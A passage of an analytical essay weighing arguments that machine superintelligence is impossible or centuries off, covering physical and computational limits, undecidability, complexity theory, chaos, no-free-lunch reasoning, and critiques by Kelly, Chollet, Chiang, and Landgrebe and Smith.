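Packing the chips more tightly would shorten the wires but trap heat. A block of chips twice as wide in every direction produces eight times the heat but has only four times the surface to lose it through. Engineers can spread the machine out instead. It could be hundreds of kilometres wide before signals travelling at the speed of light took longer to cross it than signals take to cross a brain.

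Dettmers also argues that humans have already reached the physical limit of biological intelligence. The food available to a primate species predicts how many neurons it has, he says, and humans could support a larger brain only because cooking let them absorb more energy. A pregnant woman has to feed two brains, and her gut couldn't supply enough nutrients if those brains were any bigger.

If he is right, this counts against a ceiling on machine intelligence. On his account, human brains stopped growing because the gut couldn't deliver more energy, so a larger brain might still have been cleverer. Power stations and budgets will limit a computer's energy supply instead, and shortages of those would stall progress rather than set a ceiling.

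His forecast can also be tested fairly soon. When he wrote the essay, he thought Google's latest Gemini model might signal a plateau. Genewein and colleagues list achievements from 2026 that don't look like a plateau, including an AI system translating a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. These results show that useful progress continued for some months after he thought it might have stopped. They don't show that chips are still improving, and the one or two years of scaling he forecast run until the end of 2027.

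### From physical limits to two centuries

Physics would impose a permanent ceiling at roughly the human level only if human brains were already close to the physical limit of ability, and the limits on energy, speed and distance give little reason to think they are. In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) accepts that intelligence has physical limits but suggests they may be too far away to affect anything people observe. He was replying to the computer scientist Toby Walsh, who had cited such limits as one of six reasons to doubt that AI would improve explosively. Walsh did not conclude that AI would fail to surpass people, and physical limits alone wouldn't have supported that conclusion.

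Yampolskiy also speculates that the constants of physics might change before a machine reached the limits they set, but his reply doesn't depend on this.

But the distance between brains and physical limits doesn't prove that superintelligence is possible either. Lloyd's numbers count operations, and nobody has a law that converts operations into intelligence. Genewein and colleagues also say it's hard to determine from the known limits whether a superintelligence could perform a particular feat, such as curing ageing. Someone could accept every number above and still hold that, beyond the human level, extra computation adds hardly any ability. That claim is about intelligence, so supporting it would take evidence from outside physics.

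The argument from silicon supports a delay of two centuries only if nobody finds an adequate successor to today's chips in that time. For even odds of that, the chance of finding one in any given year would have to be about 0.35%. The history of computing gives little reason to expect a chance that low. Engineers went from mechanical relays to vacuum tubes, then to separate transistors and then to integrated circuits in a few decades, and the integrated circuit is less than seventy years old. Several of those changes came while the older technology was still improving, so replacing silicon may be harder, though the search would also have far more money behind it.

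Lloyd's paper gives a good reason not to assume that a successor to silicon will arrive on schedule. He calculated in 2000 that two more decades of exponential improvement would produce computers that process information at the scale of single atoms, but commercial chips did not get there. He also noted that the trend was "a law of human ingenuity, not of nature", and that it would eventually break down. It is easy to imagine a delay of twenty or even fifty years between the end of silicon's progress and the next good technology.

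A delay of two hundred years is much harder to defend, because the brain shows that a different kind of computer can exist. It achieves human-level intelligence on 20 watts, using slow, unreliable parts that assemble themselves at body temperature. If silicon turned out to be too inefficient for superintelligence, engineers could still study the brain as a working example of something more efficient. For the delay to last centuries, they would have to go longer than electronic computers have existed without imitating the brain or finding any other way around silicon's limits.

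## The case that some problems defeat any computer

Most physical limits concern energy, speed or distance, and spending more money can ease them considerably, but mathematicians have found other limits that money cannot ease. Some problems have no general method of solution, some seem to need more steps than any computer could ever take, and some systems magnify small errors so fast that nobody can forecast them for long. If one of these limits held machines near the human level, the delay would be permanent. But these limits apply to people too, so one would prevent superintelligence only if people had nearly reached it already or had some way around it that machines lack.

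### Problems with no general solution

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to work out, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose someone wrote a checker that could do this. A programmer could build it into a new program that applies the checker to its own code, then runs forever if the checker predicts that it will stop and stops if the checker predicts that it won't. Either prediction would be wrong, so no correct checker can exist.

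Kurt Gödel had found a similar gap in mathematical proof five years earlier. If a list of axioms is consistent, strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and simple enough for a machine to recognise, then some true statements about whole numbers don't follow from it. The axioms also can't prove their own consistency.

Neither theorem prevents anyone from settling particular cases. Each of Turing's imaginary computers has a fixed number of internal states, and nearly 17 trillion different ones have five states. In 2024 a group of volunteers finished working out which of these stop when they start with a blank memory. The slowest of those that stop takes 47,176,870 steps. People have also designed a machine with fewer than 750 states that searches the standard axioms of set theory for a contradiction and stops if it finds one. If those axioms are consistent, the machine never stops, but nobody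 can prove this from the axioms themselves. A very clever machine would face the same obstacle there as a human mathematician, but it might still settle many other cases that no human could.

Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argued in 2021 that no program can decide, for every possible machine, whether people could safely contain it, since such a program would also solve the halting problem. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, disputes their reasoning and finds that questions of this kind aren't always undecidable. Even if Alfonseca's group is right, this limit needn't prevent self-improvement. To know how its successor will behave, a machine doesn't have to judge every possible machine. It can choose a design that it understands, as engineers already do.

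Fox thinks a machine almost certainly couldn't solve the halting problem, even by using exotic physics. As far as anyone knows, everything physical obeys quantum mechanics. A quantum computer could simulate any quantum system, and an ordinary computer could simulate the quantum computer, though perhaps exponentially more slowly. So an ordinary computer with enough time and memory can compute anything that any physical object can. This claim, the physical Church–Turing thesis, is well supported but unproven, and it covers brains as well as machines.

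### Do people see truths that machines can't?

Incomputability would therefore keep machines less capable than people only if human thought isn't subject to the same limit. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that it isn't, and Penrose developed the argument in two later books. If a mathematician's reasoning followed a program, that program would amount to a set of axioms and rules, so by Gödel's theorem there would be a true statement that it couldn't prove. But the mathematician can see that this statement is true, so she isn't following that program. The same goes for any other program.

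The weak point is the claim that the mathematician can see that Gödel's statement is true. The statement is true only if the axioms are consistent, so she must first know that her own reasoning is consistent. She can prove only that if the system is consistent, then the statement is true, and the system can prove that as well. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960, before Lucas published. Able logicians have also been wrong about consistency. Gottlob Frege spent years building a logical foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him that it contained a contradiction.

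Paul Benacerraf, another philosopher, pointed out that a person might be a machine without being able to discover which one, in which case she couldn't write down the statement that her own program fails to prove. C. H. Whiteley made a related point with a joke sentence, "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Everyone else can see that it's true, but Lucas can't say so without contradicting himself, and nobody concludes that he is less intelligent than the rest of us.

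Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion from his own theorem. In a 1951 lecture he said that either the human mind surpasses every machine, or there are problems about whole numbers that people can never solve. Lucas and Penrose need the first possibility to be true, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer it to the second. Penrose also relies on his conjecture about quantum processes in the brain, but as Chalmers replied, an artificial device might use such processes too.

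So even if the argument succeeded, it would rule out only ordinary computers. To imply a long delay to superintelligence, it would also have to apply to a large share of intellectual work, not just one kind of mathematical insight. AI systems have recently produced a series of proofs, which makes mathematics an unpromising starting point for the argument.

### An unreachable top score

Incomputability also limits the best-known formal scale of intelligence. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed scoring an agent by the reward it earns on average across every environment that a computer could simulate. In symbols, the score of an agent π is

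Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all such environments μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in an environment, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. An environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer than another's therefore counts about a thousandth as much. (This preference for simple environments is how the scale avoids the no-free-lunch theorems, which treat all possible problems as equally likely.)

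Hutter had already described AIXI, the agent that gets the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment that fits what it has observed, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No agent can beat AIXI on this average, though a specialised program can beat it at a particular task.

No computer can run AIXI. Weighing an environment correctly requires knowing which programs reproduce AIXI's observations, and some programs may run forever without it becoming clear that they will never produce them. A computer can only approximate the answer from below, by running every program up to a certain length for a certain time and adding up the weights of those that reproduce the observations so far. Running the programs for longer can only raise the total towards the true value, but nobody can tell how much is still missing.

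Genewein and colleagues note that algorithms of this kind are guaranteed to get better with more computation. But the brute-force versions need rapidly growing amounts of computation for steady gains, because each extra bit of program length doubles the number of programs to try. A computer a million times as fast can examine programs only about 20 bits longer. Researchers have built more efficient approximations, including one that learned noughts and crosses and a simplified Pac-Man, but none has become a practical route to general intelligence.

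No computer can reach the maximum of the Legg–Hutter scale, but the scale has no lower point at which improvement must stop. We also can't use it to tell how close people are to the top, since nobody can calculate a person's score. The score depends on the programming language used to measure simplicity, and an average over all computable worlds may be a poor guide to success in this one. A defender of a low ceiling can reject the scale for these reasons, but someone who accepts it can't infer that the ceiling is low from the fact that perfect intelligence is incomputable.

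### Problems that take too long

Most useful problems do have a general solution, and the difficulty is how long it takes. Computer scientists call a method efficient if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, such as its square or cube. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an efficient method can solve in every case. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which an efficient method can check the evidence for a "yes", even if finding that evidence is hard. Nobody has proved that the two classes differ, though most experts believe they do. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient method for solving it would make it possible to solve every problem in NP efficiently.

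One famous example is the travelling-salesman problem, in which a salesman has to visit every city on a list once and return home by the shortest possible route. One exact method takes about 2ⁿ steps for *n* cities, ignoring a smaller factor. Every extra city doubles the work, so if one computer can handle 50 cities in a week, a computer a million times as fast can handle only about 70. Even a computer that performed all 10¹²⁰ operations in Lloyd's limit for the universe could not solve the problem for 400 cities with this method.

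Yet people have solved much larger cases. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes one with 24,978 places in Sweden. In March 2003, Keld Helsgaun found a route of 855,597 units. By June, researchers had proved that no route could be shorter than 855,528 units, so his could be improved by less than a hundredth of one percent. Proving that it was the shortest took until May 2004 and the equivalent of 85 years of work by a single computer.

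The Swedish computation took far fewer than 2²⁴⁹⁷⁸ steps. Solvers of this kind begin with an easier problem in which the salesman may, for example, travel half of one road and half of another. No real route can be shorter than the answer to this easier problem. The solver then adds rules that exclude impossible routes, which raises this minimum until it equals the length of the best real route. The method could still take exponential time on some maps, but it works well on many that people care about.

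The essayist Gwern Branwen gives further examples in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Researchers have found the shortest route through 85,900 cities. By 2007 they had also found a route for a world tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible.

These successes depend partly on geography. On a map, going directly from one city to another is never longer than going through a third, which helps a solver find good routes. If the distances could be any numbers, and P differs from NP, no efficient method could guarantee a route even within a thousand times the shortest length. So for some problems, approximating the answer is as hard as finding it. But such a guarantee has to cover the worst case, and a machine can be very useful without one.

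Chess shows how little a worst-case limit may matter. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that the time needed to play perfectly grows exponentially with the size of the board, and their proof doesn't depend on P differing from NP. In 1997 a computer beat the world champion on an ordinary board without needing to play perfectly.

### Does hardness prevent runaway improvement?

The technologist and writer Ramez Naam used complexity theory to argue against an intelligence explosion. He suspected that designing a mind gets much harder, perhaps exponentially, as the mind gets more intelligent. A reader, Paul Baumbart, turned the idea into a model. In the model, intelligence is the ability to do AI research, and a design team with ability 1 can build a machine with ability 2. In most versions, each later machine brings a smaller gain, and progress levels off.

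Suppose the difficulty of building a machine grows with the square of its ability, and every generation gets the same amount of time. If designers with ability 1 build a machine with ability 2, that machine can take on a task twice as hard as they could, so it builds a successor with ability 2.83. That successor builds one with ability 3.36, and ability approaches a limit of 4 over later generations. If difficulty instead grows as eˣ, where x is ability, the limit is about 3.1.

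Naam was right that these assumptions allow no runaway, but the machines still end up three or four times as good at AI research as the whole team that started the process. Baumbart's model also leaves out hardware progress made without the machines, and over two centuries the builders could spend longer on each generation. If each took ten times as long, the machines would approach 40 times the original team's ability if difficulty grows with the square, and about 6 times if it grows exponentially. Exponential difficulty is thus a serious obstacle, but it wouldn't clearly stop improvement short of superintelligence. Nothing in complexity theory establishes that designing minds is exponentially hard.

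Naam also gave a more pessimistic example in which a machine twice as intelligent as its designers could build only a machine 70% as intelligent as itself. That figure follows if a designer with ability *N* can build only a machine with ability √*N*. Under that rule, designers with ability 1 could never have built the machine with ability 2.

Branwen sets out the wider argument, which starts from the claim that most tasks an intelligent agent faces belong to hard complexity classes. Even the best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger cases than its rivals. Solving them brings only slightly larger rewards, and those have small consequences. The conclusion is that AI will change little, however intelligent it becomes.

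He disputes nearly every step of the argument. The theorems usually concern exact solutions to the worst cases, while real agents can accept good approximations, use what they know about typical cases, or change the problem. A warehouse owner can paint lines on the floor instead of building a robot that navigates as well as a person. Complexity classes also leave out speed by design, so two agents can face the same steep growth in difficulty and still differ enormously in what they get done. An agent that earns more from its work can buy more computers. And a small advantage can bring a large reward, as in a winner-take-all contest.

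Branwen claims that any one of these objections would destroy the argument. They do defeat it as he states it, but a weaker version survives, in which many valuable tasks are hard even in typical cases and also hard to approximate. Modern codes are an example, since cryptographers deliberately choose problems whose typical cases appear to be hard. Codebreakers mostly avoid the mathematics by stealing keys or exploiting faulty software, and anyone who expects a low ceiling on what machines can do would have to show why they couldn't find similar workarounds for other tasks. They would also have to explain why people do so well at these tasks. Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist whom Branwen quotes, observes that P ≠ NP would plausibly limit brains as much as computers, and that machines could surpass people by having better rules of thumb.

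### A theorem about learning from people

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues try to prove a stronger claim, that nobody can in practice create human-like AI by training it on human behaviour. They imagine an engineer who can collect error-free examples of what people do in different situations, as many as she has time for. She may use any learning method, even one that nobody has invented yet. She must find a program, no longer than a set length, whose behaviour is human-like somewhat more often than it would be by chance.

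Van Rooij and colleagues prove that no efficient method can always succeed at this task, assuming that some problems in NP can't be solved efficiently even by computers that make random choices. They start from a problem already known to be hard, which is to tell from samples of data whether some short program predicts the data perfectly or none predicts it noticeably better than chance. An engineer with a reliable and efficient learning method could solve this problem by trying to learn the data and testing the result. Since the problem is hard, no such method exists. They accept that human thought may be a form of computation, so their claim is about how hard it is to find the right program, and they don't deny that one exists.

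Michael Guerzhoy replied the same year that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the data. The hard problem allows data with almost any pattern, including patterns that conceal a short program extremely well. Human behaviour has particular patterns, and the proof doesn't show that these are among the hard ones. He argued that repairing the proof would require defining "human-like" precisely and accounting for the built-in tendencies of each learning system, which make some patterns much easier to learn than others.

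Guerzhoy's objection seems right, and it also applies to the travelling salesman problem. A proof that no method handles every case doesn't show how hard the interesting case is. Language models already predict human writing far better than chance. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns how the computation needed grows as situations get larger and more complicated. But it suggests that human behaviour is not the worst case.

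The theorem would imply a delay of centuries only if it also covered every other route to superintelligence. It deals only with learning from behaviour, so it doesn't apply to copying the brain's internal structure. And a machine that far exceeds people at science and engineering doesn't have to behave like a person.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The theory of hard problems rests on conjectures, and one of the most widely used, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, may recently have been disproved. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting on-off switches to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three switches. The hypothesis holds that the worst cases take at least 2^(*cn*) steps for *n* switches, where *c* is some fixed number above zero. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed it around 1999. Anthropic estimates that more than 800 papers have relied on it, according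 to Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*.

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had found a faster algorithm, which would refute the hypothesis. A few hours later Anthropic announced a nearly identical proof by its own model. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that OpenAI's model found its proof on 16 October and that the company checked it the next day with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* explains that the version checked in Lean gives a slightly weaker limit on the running time than the written paper. That limit would still be enough to refute the hypothesis.

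Impagliazzo and Paturi are helping to organise an independent review with Ryan Williams of MIT. Williams, who had long doubted the hypothesis, told AFP that he felt vindicated (The Standard, *Shock, vindication, regret*). All three have warned that their participation doesn't certify the result. On 25 November Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted another argument against the hypothesis. In early December Eurasia Review still described the AI results as claims under examination. Some experts, including Aaronson (2026) in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, already call them a refutation.

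If the claims hold up, hard problems could become much easier, though still hard. Eurasia Review uses the example of a method that takes 2 to the power √*n* steps, which is not the running time in either paper. A computer that can perform 2⁵⁰ steps could then handle 2,500 switches rather than 50, and making it a million times faster would add about 2,400 switches rather than 20. In practice the new algorithms may help much less, because a method that is faster on enormous cases can be slower on all the cases anyone wants to solve. Impagliazzo expects no immediate consequences for almost anyone outside his field.

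The claims also leave P ≠ NP open. Aaronson lowered his confidence in it from 97% to 95% when he heard about them, then raised it to 96% after AI systems produced proofs of a related conjecture in algebra. He remains almost sure that hard problems exist. The episode is still a reason not to treat a conjectured limit as a firm one. People believed the hypothesis partly because decades of searching had produced no fast enough algorithm, and AI systems may now have found one.

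### The limits of prediction

A different limit applies even when a machine has plenty of computing power. In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published a simple model of moving air in which two almost identical starting points led to completely different outcomes. In chaotic systems like this, small errors in measuring the present state grow exponentially. An error of size *e* becomes about *e* × 2^(*t*/*d*) after time *t*, where *d* is the time an error takes to double.

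Better measurements extend the forecast only a little. Halving the initial error adds one doubling time. Making the data a thousand times as accurate adds about ten, since 2¹⁰ is roughly a thousand, and making it a million times as accurate adds only about twenty.

Errors in the starting data limit how far ahead forecasters can predict the weather. In 2019 Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated that forecasts of day-to-day weather outside the tropics were useful for about ten days, and that reducing those errors tenfold would add up to five more. Ten is about 3.3 doublings, so their estimate fits errors that double around every day and a half. At that rate, data a thousand times as accurate would add 15 days.

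In the real atmosphere, each improvement in the data probably extends the forecast by less than the one before, because errors in small features such as thunderstorms double within hours and then spread to larger ones. This is why meteorologists often put the absolute limit on weather forecasts at about two weeks, however good the instruments.

AI has reopened the question of where that limit lies. In 2025 Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim took GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind, and adjusted its starting data until its forecasts matched the weather that followed. The adjusted forecasts stayed useful for more than 30 days. But the adjustments relied on hindsight, which a real forecaster doesn't have. They also helped a second AI model much less, so some of them were probably correcting GraphCast's faults. Small errors may also grow more slowly in AI models than in the real atmosphere.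 The experiment is a reason to doubt the two-week figure, but it doesn't establish a longer one.

Chaos rules out only some kinds of prediction. We can predict that London will be warmer next July than in January, even though we can't predict whether it will rain there on a particular day that month. An agent can also control a system instead of forecasting it. Branwen quotes a remark attributed to von Neumann, that people will predict the stable processes and control the unstable ones. A chaotic system responds strongly to small pushes, so a controller that keeps measuring it can sometimes steer it with little force. In the 1980s, for example, NASA used small thruster burns and the Moon's gravity to redirect an old spacecraft to a comet. Global weather would be far harder to steer, because the controller would have to track and correct too many disturbances at once.

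Weather forecasting may already be fairly close to a permanent limit. If Zhang's group is right, a superintelligence with much better data might extend a ten-day forecast by only a week or so. Some questions about markets, elections and wars may have similar limits, especially since people change their behaviour when they hear a forecast. But chaos would prevent superintelligence only if a large share of intellectual work resembled predicting the weather several weeks ahead, and proving a theorem, finding a fault in a program and designing an engine don't resemble it.

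## The case that intelligence cannot rise far above the human kind

Chaos and computational hardness limit people as well as machines, so neither explains why machines should stop near the human level. Some critics look for the reason in intelligence itself, doubting that it is a single quantity a machine could have much more of, or that a mind can develop beyond what its surroundings allow. Others doubt that anyone can model a mind in software, or that a machine trained on human ideas could form new ones.

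### Is there a scale to climb?

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium, 2017), the technology writer Kevin Kelly objects to the picture of intelligence as a ladder, with mice near the bottom, people higher up and machines about to climb past them. He points out that biologists gave up a similar ladder of evolution because every living species has been evolving for the same length of time. He thinks intelligence is a collection of many abilities. A squirrel can remember for years where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do, and a calculator is better than anyone at arithmetic. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase and that future machines will think differently from us rather than rank above us.

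The first half of this argument is plausible, but the conclusion doesn't follow. If intelligence consists of fifty separate abilities, we can't always say which of two minds is more intelligent, since each may be better at some of them. But a machine that beat the best people at 48 of the fifty would still be a superintelligence, because the definition only requires it to beat them at nearly all intellectual tasks.

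Kelly therefore needs a reason why no machine could be that good at so many things at once. He cites the engineering maxim that nobody can optimise every dimension of a design, so a general-purpose machine will do each job worse than a specialised one. He notes that after two hundred years of industry, machines as a class can beat any person at running, lifting and cutting, yet no single machine beats an average person at everything.

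That comparison fits physical machines better than software. It is hard to combine a crane with a racing car, but programs can share a computer and exchange results in a fraction of a second. Genewein and colleagues describe AI systems that pass parts of a problem to specialised tools such as code interpreters and simulators. If some machine could outdo people at nearly every kind of intellectual work, even if no single machine could do it all, a program that sent each task to the right machine would be close to superintelligence.

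Kelly also observes that every physical quantity we know of is finite, so intelligence presumably is too, and he asks, "what evidence do we have that the limit is not us?" Some evidence comes from our ancestors, whose brains grew for millions of years even though larger brains needed more food. Eliezer Yudkowsky infers that extra brain brought increasing returns over that period, which would be surprising if ability were about to level off. This doesn't prove that the returns would have continued, but it shifts some of the burden of proof back to Kelly.

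Two of Kelly's other points do not bear on whether intelligence has a ceiling. He argues that only brain-like tissue could run a very human-like mind at a reasonable speed and cost, but a superintelligence doesn't have to resemble a human. He also attacks "thinkism", his term for the belief that more intelligence is enough to solve problems such as ageing. He points out that cells take time to grow and that physicists a thousand times cleverer would still need a particle collider. Kelly accepts that AI will still greatly speed up science, and ends by conceding that he could be wrong about all of this.

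### No free lunch

In a July 2017 essay, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel tried to give Kelly's trade-offs a firmer basis. He started from the no-free-lunch theorems of David Wolpert and William Macready. According to these theorems, a problem-solving method that does better than average on one class of problems must do correspondingly worse on the rest.

A simple case is guessing a series of three coin flips. A guesser who has seen two heads and expects a third will be right if the series is heads, heads, heads and wrong if it is heads, heads, tails. If both series count equally, expecting heads is no better than expecting tails. The same is true at every flip and for series of any length, so every method of guessing is right exactly half the time when averaged over all possible series.

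The theorem holds only because every possible series counts equally. Under that assumption, someone who had seen a thousand heads in a row would still have no reason to expect another. No creature could learn anything from experience, and a person would be no better at solving problems than a lizard. People do learn from experience, so some patterns must be more likely than others in our world.

Yudkowsky works through this point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he worked. The AI researcher François Chollet had cited the same theorem as proof that general intelligence doesn't exist. Yudkowsky's example is a rule used by the mathematician Laplace. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule puts the probability of heads on the next flip at (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2), so after four heads and no tails,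 the chance of another head is 5/6. This rule soon learns the bias of any unfair coin, and it loses very little on a fair one. But it can't recognise a strict alternation of heads and tails, which a person would spot at once. One method can therefore do better than another across many more of the situations that actually occur, and the theorem doesn't rule out a machine having that advantage over a person.

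Hoel knew about this gap and wrote that he didn't want to rely on the mathematics, because it covers every possible problem, however likely each one is. He instead proposed a looser "No Free Lunch principle" and defended it by analogy. People can define an organism that is fitter than every living thing in that thing's own habitat. It would breed faster than bacteria, withstand more heat than the microbes at deep-sea vents and hunt better than a pack of orcas. Hoel argued that no such organism could exist, because adapting to one habitat makes an organism less fit in another, and that people can likewise define a superintelligence but never build one. As evidence, he cited tests in which simple game-playing programs each did well at some computer games and badly at others.

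One of Hoel's readers gave probably the best answer. Trade-offs force a choice only once a design has reached the limit of what is possible, and Hoel's principle doesn't show that people are anywhere near that limit. Speed has a maximum too, but machines can still travel far faster than people. The organism in the analogy also has to beat every specialist in its own habitat, while a superintelligence only has to beat people, who are specialists in very little intellectual work and did not evolve to prove theorems. A computer can also load a different program when its task changes, which an orca can't match by swapping its fins for legs when it comes ashore.

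Hoel has since revised part of his view. In a later note, he accepts that single AI systems now do well at many tasks, and he expects human-equivalent AI in his lifetime, but he still thinks true superintelligence is impossible.

### A mind and its surroundings

In *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, Chollet argues instead that a mind can do only what its body, culture and tools allow. A human brain in an octopus's body, he suggests, might not survive for more than a few days. Children who grow up without human company never properly learn to speak. A brilliant person born 10,000 years ago would have known one language of a few thousand words and could have accomplished very little. Even today, people with extraordinary IQs don't solve all the outstanding problems or take over the world. Chollet concludes that making a brain or a machine more intelligent won't by itself achieve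 much.

Yudkowsky accepts that every mind needs some experience, but denies that it must need a lot. He argues that if an AI needed three days to learn to control an octopus's body, the delay wouldn't matter. He also doesn't think feral children show that human intelligence comes mostly from upbringing. Human infants have nearly always had company, so there was no selection pressure for a brain that could develop without it.

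He responds to the objection that brilliant people don't take over the world by arguing that human brains are all very similar. John von Neumann's brain wasn't a hundred times the normal size, and it didn't run ten thousand times as fast. We therefore can't learn much from the differences between people about what a very different mind could do. Someone who judged by the cleverest chimpanzees could have concluded that no primate would ever walk on the Moon.

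Chollet's strongest point is that people don't invent much alone. Generations of people with books, computers and institutions produced AI, and he thinks no single machine could match that effort and build a better AI. Yudkowsky answers with Go, a board game that people had studied for many centuries. In 2017 a program called AlphaGo Zero, trained on no human games, played against itself for three days and became far stronger than any person without drawing on that accumulated knowledge.

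AlphaGo Zero is a good counterexample to the general claim that one machine can't outdo a civilisation, but it is weaker evidence about science. The rules of Go fit in a short program, so AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games in a perfect copy of its surroundings. Nobody has a perfect copy of a cell or an economy. Chollet's argument therefore remains fairly strong wherever a learner has to wait for results from the real world.

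The two also disagree about growth. Chollet claims that bottlenecks always appear when a system improves itself, so science has progressed at a roughly steady rate despite ever more researchers and better tools. Yudkowsky agrees that recent science hasn't sped up, though he blames much of this on bureaucracy. But he doesn't think bottlenecks must always prevent faster growth, since the world economy has grown exponentially for a long time as people found ways around them. Still, he expects that if AI researchers could think a thousand times as fast, their field would move only perhaps fifty times as fast, because they would still have to wait for their experiments.

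Chollet expects superhuman AI to be built, though people often read his essay as an argument against it. "It is civilization as a whole that will create superhuman AI," he writes. But he denies that such an AI could then quickly produce something better by itself. He mentions in passing that superhuman AIs will be "developed collectively over centuries", which is the kind of delay at issue here, but he gives no calculation to support it.

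In 2019 Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills. He also published ARC, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must work out a new rule from a few examples. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026), a paper on how AI systems might invent concepts, credits ARC with making this kind of learning central to AI testing. By Chollet's measure, intelligence can be more or less general, which is easier to defend than his earlier claim that general intelligence doesn't exist. The measure also gives no reason to expect machines to stop improving once they learn as efficiently as people do.

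### Defining a better machine into existence

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang made a more basic objection to self-improving AI in a 2021 *New Yorker* essay, *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, arguing that defining something doesn't make it possible. He compared Good's reasoning to Saint Anselm's proof that God exists, which begins by defining God as the greatest being anyone can imagine. Good likewise began by defining a machine that surpasses people at everything intellectual, including the design of machines.

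Chiang is right that Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine doesn't show that people can build one. Good's conclusion assumes that somebody builds the first such machine, and the reasons for thinking this is possible have to come from elsewhere, such as Chalmers's argument from brain emulation. Chiang therefore removes one bad reason to expect superintelligence but gives no reason to expect a limit on intelligence.

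Chiang also argues from experience, in a passage that Hoel quotes but doesn't accept. Plenty of people have an IQ of 130, and some have one of 160, but none has ever raised another person's IQ from 70 to 100. If people can't do that, Chiang suggests, we should doubt that a clever machine could make an even cleverer one. Like the parody of the superteacher, this argument fails because programmers can alter an AI system in ways that no teacher can alter a brain.

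Even if Chiang and Chollet are right that machines will never improve themselves quickly, that should change a two-century forecast only modestly. An intelligence explosion would be a fast way to reach superintelligence, but in two hundred years people might also get there by slowly improving the machines.

### Can anyone model a mind?

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023), Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith go much further than Kelly or Chollet. They claim to show that no computer will ever match the general intelligence of a crow, let alone a person. Their argument has five steps.

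1. To build human-level AI, people would need technology at least as intelligent as a human being.
2. The only way to make such technology is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. To emulate a system in software, people need a mathematical model that predicts how the system will behave.
4. No such model is possible for a complex system.
5. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.

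On this argument, human-level AI is impossible. Superintelligence is therefore impossible too, because a self-improving machine would need human help in its early stages and would have to be as capable as a person to persuade people to provide that help.

Unlike Penrose, Landgrebe and Smith accept that the brain obeys the known laws of physics, but they hold that nobody can use those laws to predict what it will do, because too many causes act on it at once. They regard this obstacle as mathematical, like the one that makes the halting problem unsolvable, so they think more data or faster computers wouldn't help. They compare human-level AI to a perpetual motion machine, and say that making such AI possible would take a greater advance than the invention of calculus.

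They argue that learning from examples can't get around the obstacle either. A system trained on samples will work only if the samples are representative, and no collection of conversations can be representative, because each conversation depends on its setting and on what the speakers leave unsaid. They attribute AI's success at Go to the game's fixed rules and narrow range of situations, and don't expect it to carry over to the open world.

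The third step is the weakest. Predicting what a particular brain will do is much harder than building something with the same abilities. A weather model can't forecast the rain in London three weeks from now, but it can produce realistic English weather for as long as it runs. Similarly, an emulated brain might soon think different thoughts from the original and still be just as clever. So even if Landgrebe and Smith are right that nobody will ever have a model that predicts a person's behaviour, human-level AI could still be possible.

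The second step is also open to doubt. Engineers train language models to predict text, without copying the brain's cells or chemistry, and the training produces abilities that nobody designed. The trained network is itself a mathematical model, as Landgrebe and Smith would answer, but it doesn't have to be a model of a brain.

Language models are the best available test of the book, because one of its chapters is about "why conversation machines are doomed to fail". People now hold long conversations with these models on subjects nobody chose beforehand. The models usually follow what is said and respond sensibly, even though their training text can't have included those conversations and was no more representative than any other collection. So the lack of representative samples isn't the barrier that Landgrebe and Smith took it to be.

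Landgrebe and Smith can still defend their conclusion. They require a machine to cope with the world about as well as people do, and Genewein and colleagues report that current models still struggle to make reliable decisions in changing, interactive settings. Many of the best recent results, such as faster ways to multiply matrices and better circuits for production chips, also come from areas with firm rules, where a computer can check each attempt. But AI systems have searched for new uses for existing drugs, where the rules are much less clear. The record so far contradicts the reasons Landgrebe and Smith gave for their conclusion, though it doesn't yet include a human-level machine, which would refute the conclusion itself.

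### The abstraction barrier

According to a more recent argument, language models are very capable but may be limited by the source of their ideas. They learn from the writing of people who have already divided the world into concepts such as forces, genes and prices. Alexander Lerchner of Google DeepMind suspects that a model trained this way can recombine these concepts endlessly but can't form fundamentally new ones. Genewein and colleagues, who include Lerchner, call this possible limit the abstraction barrier.

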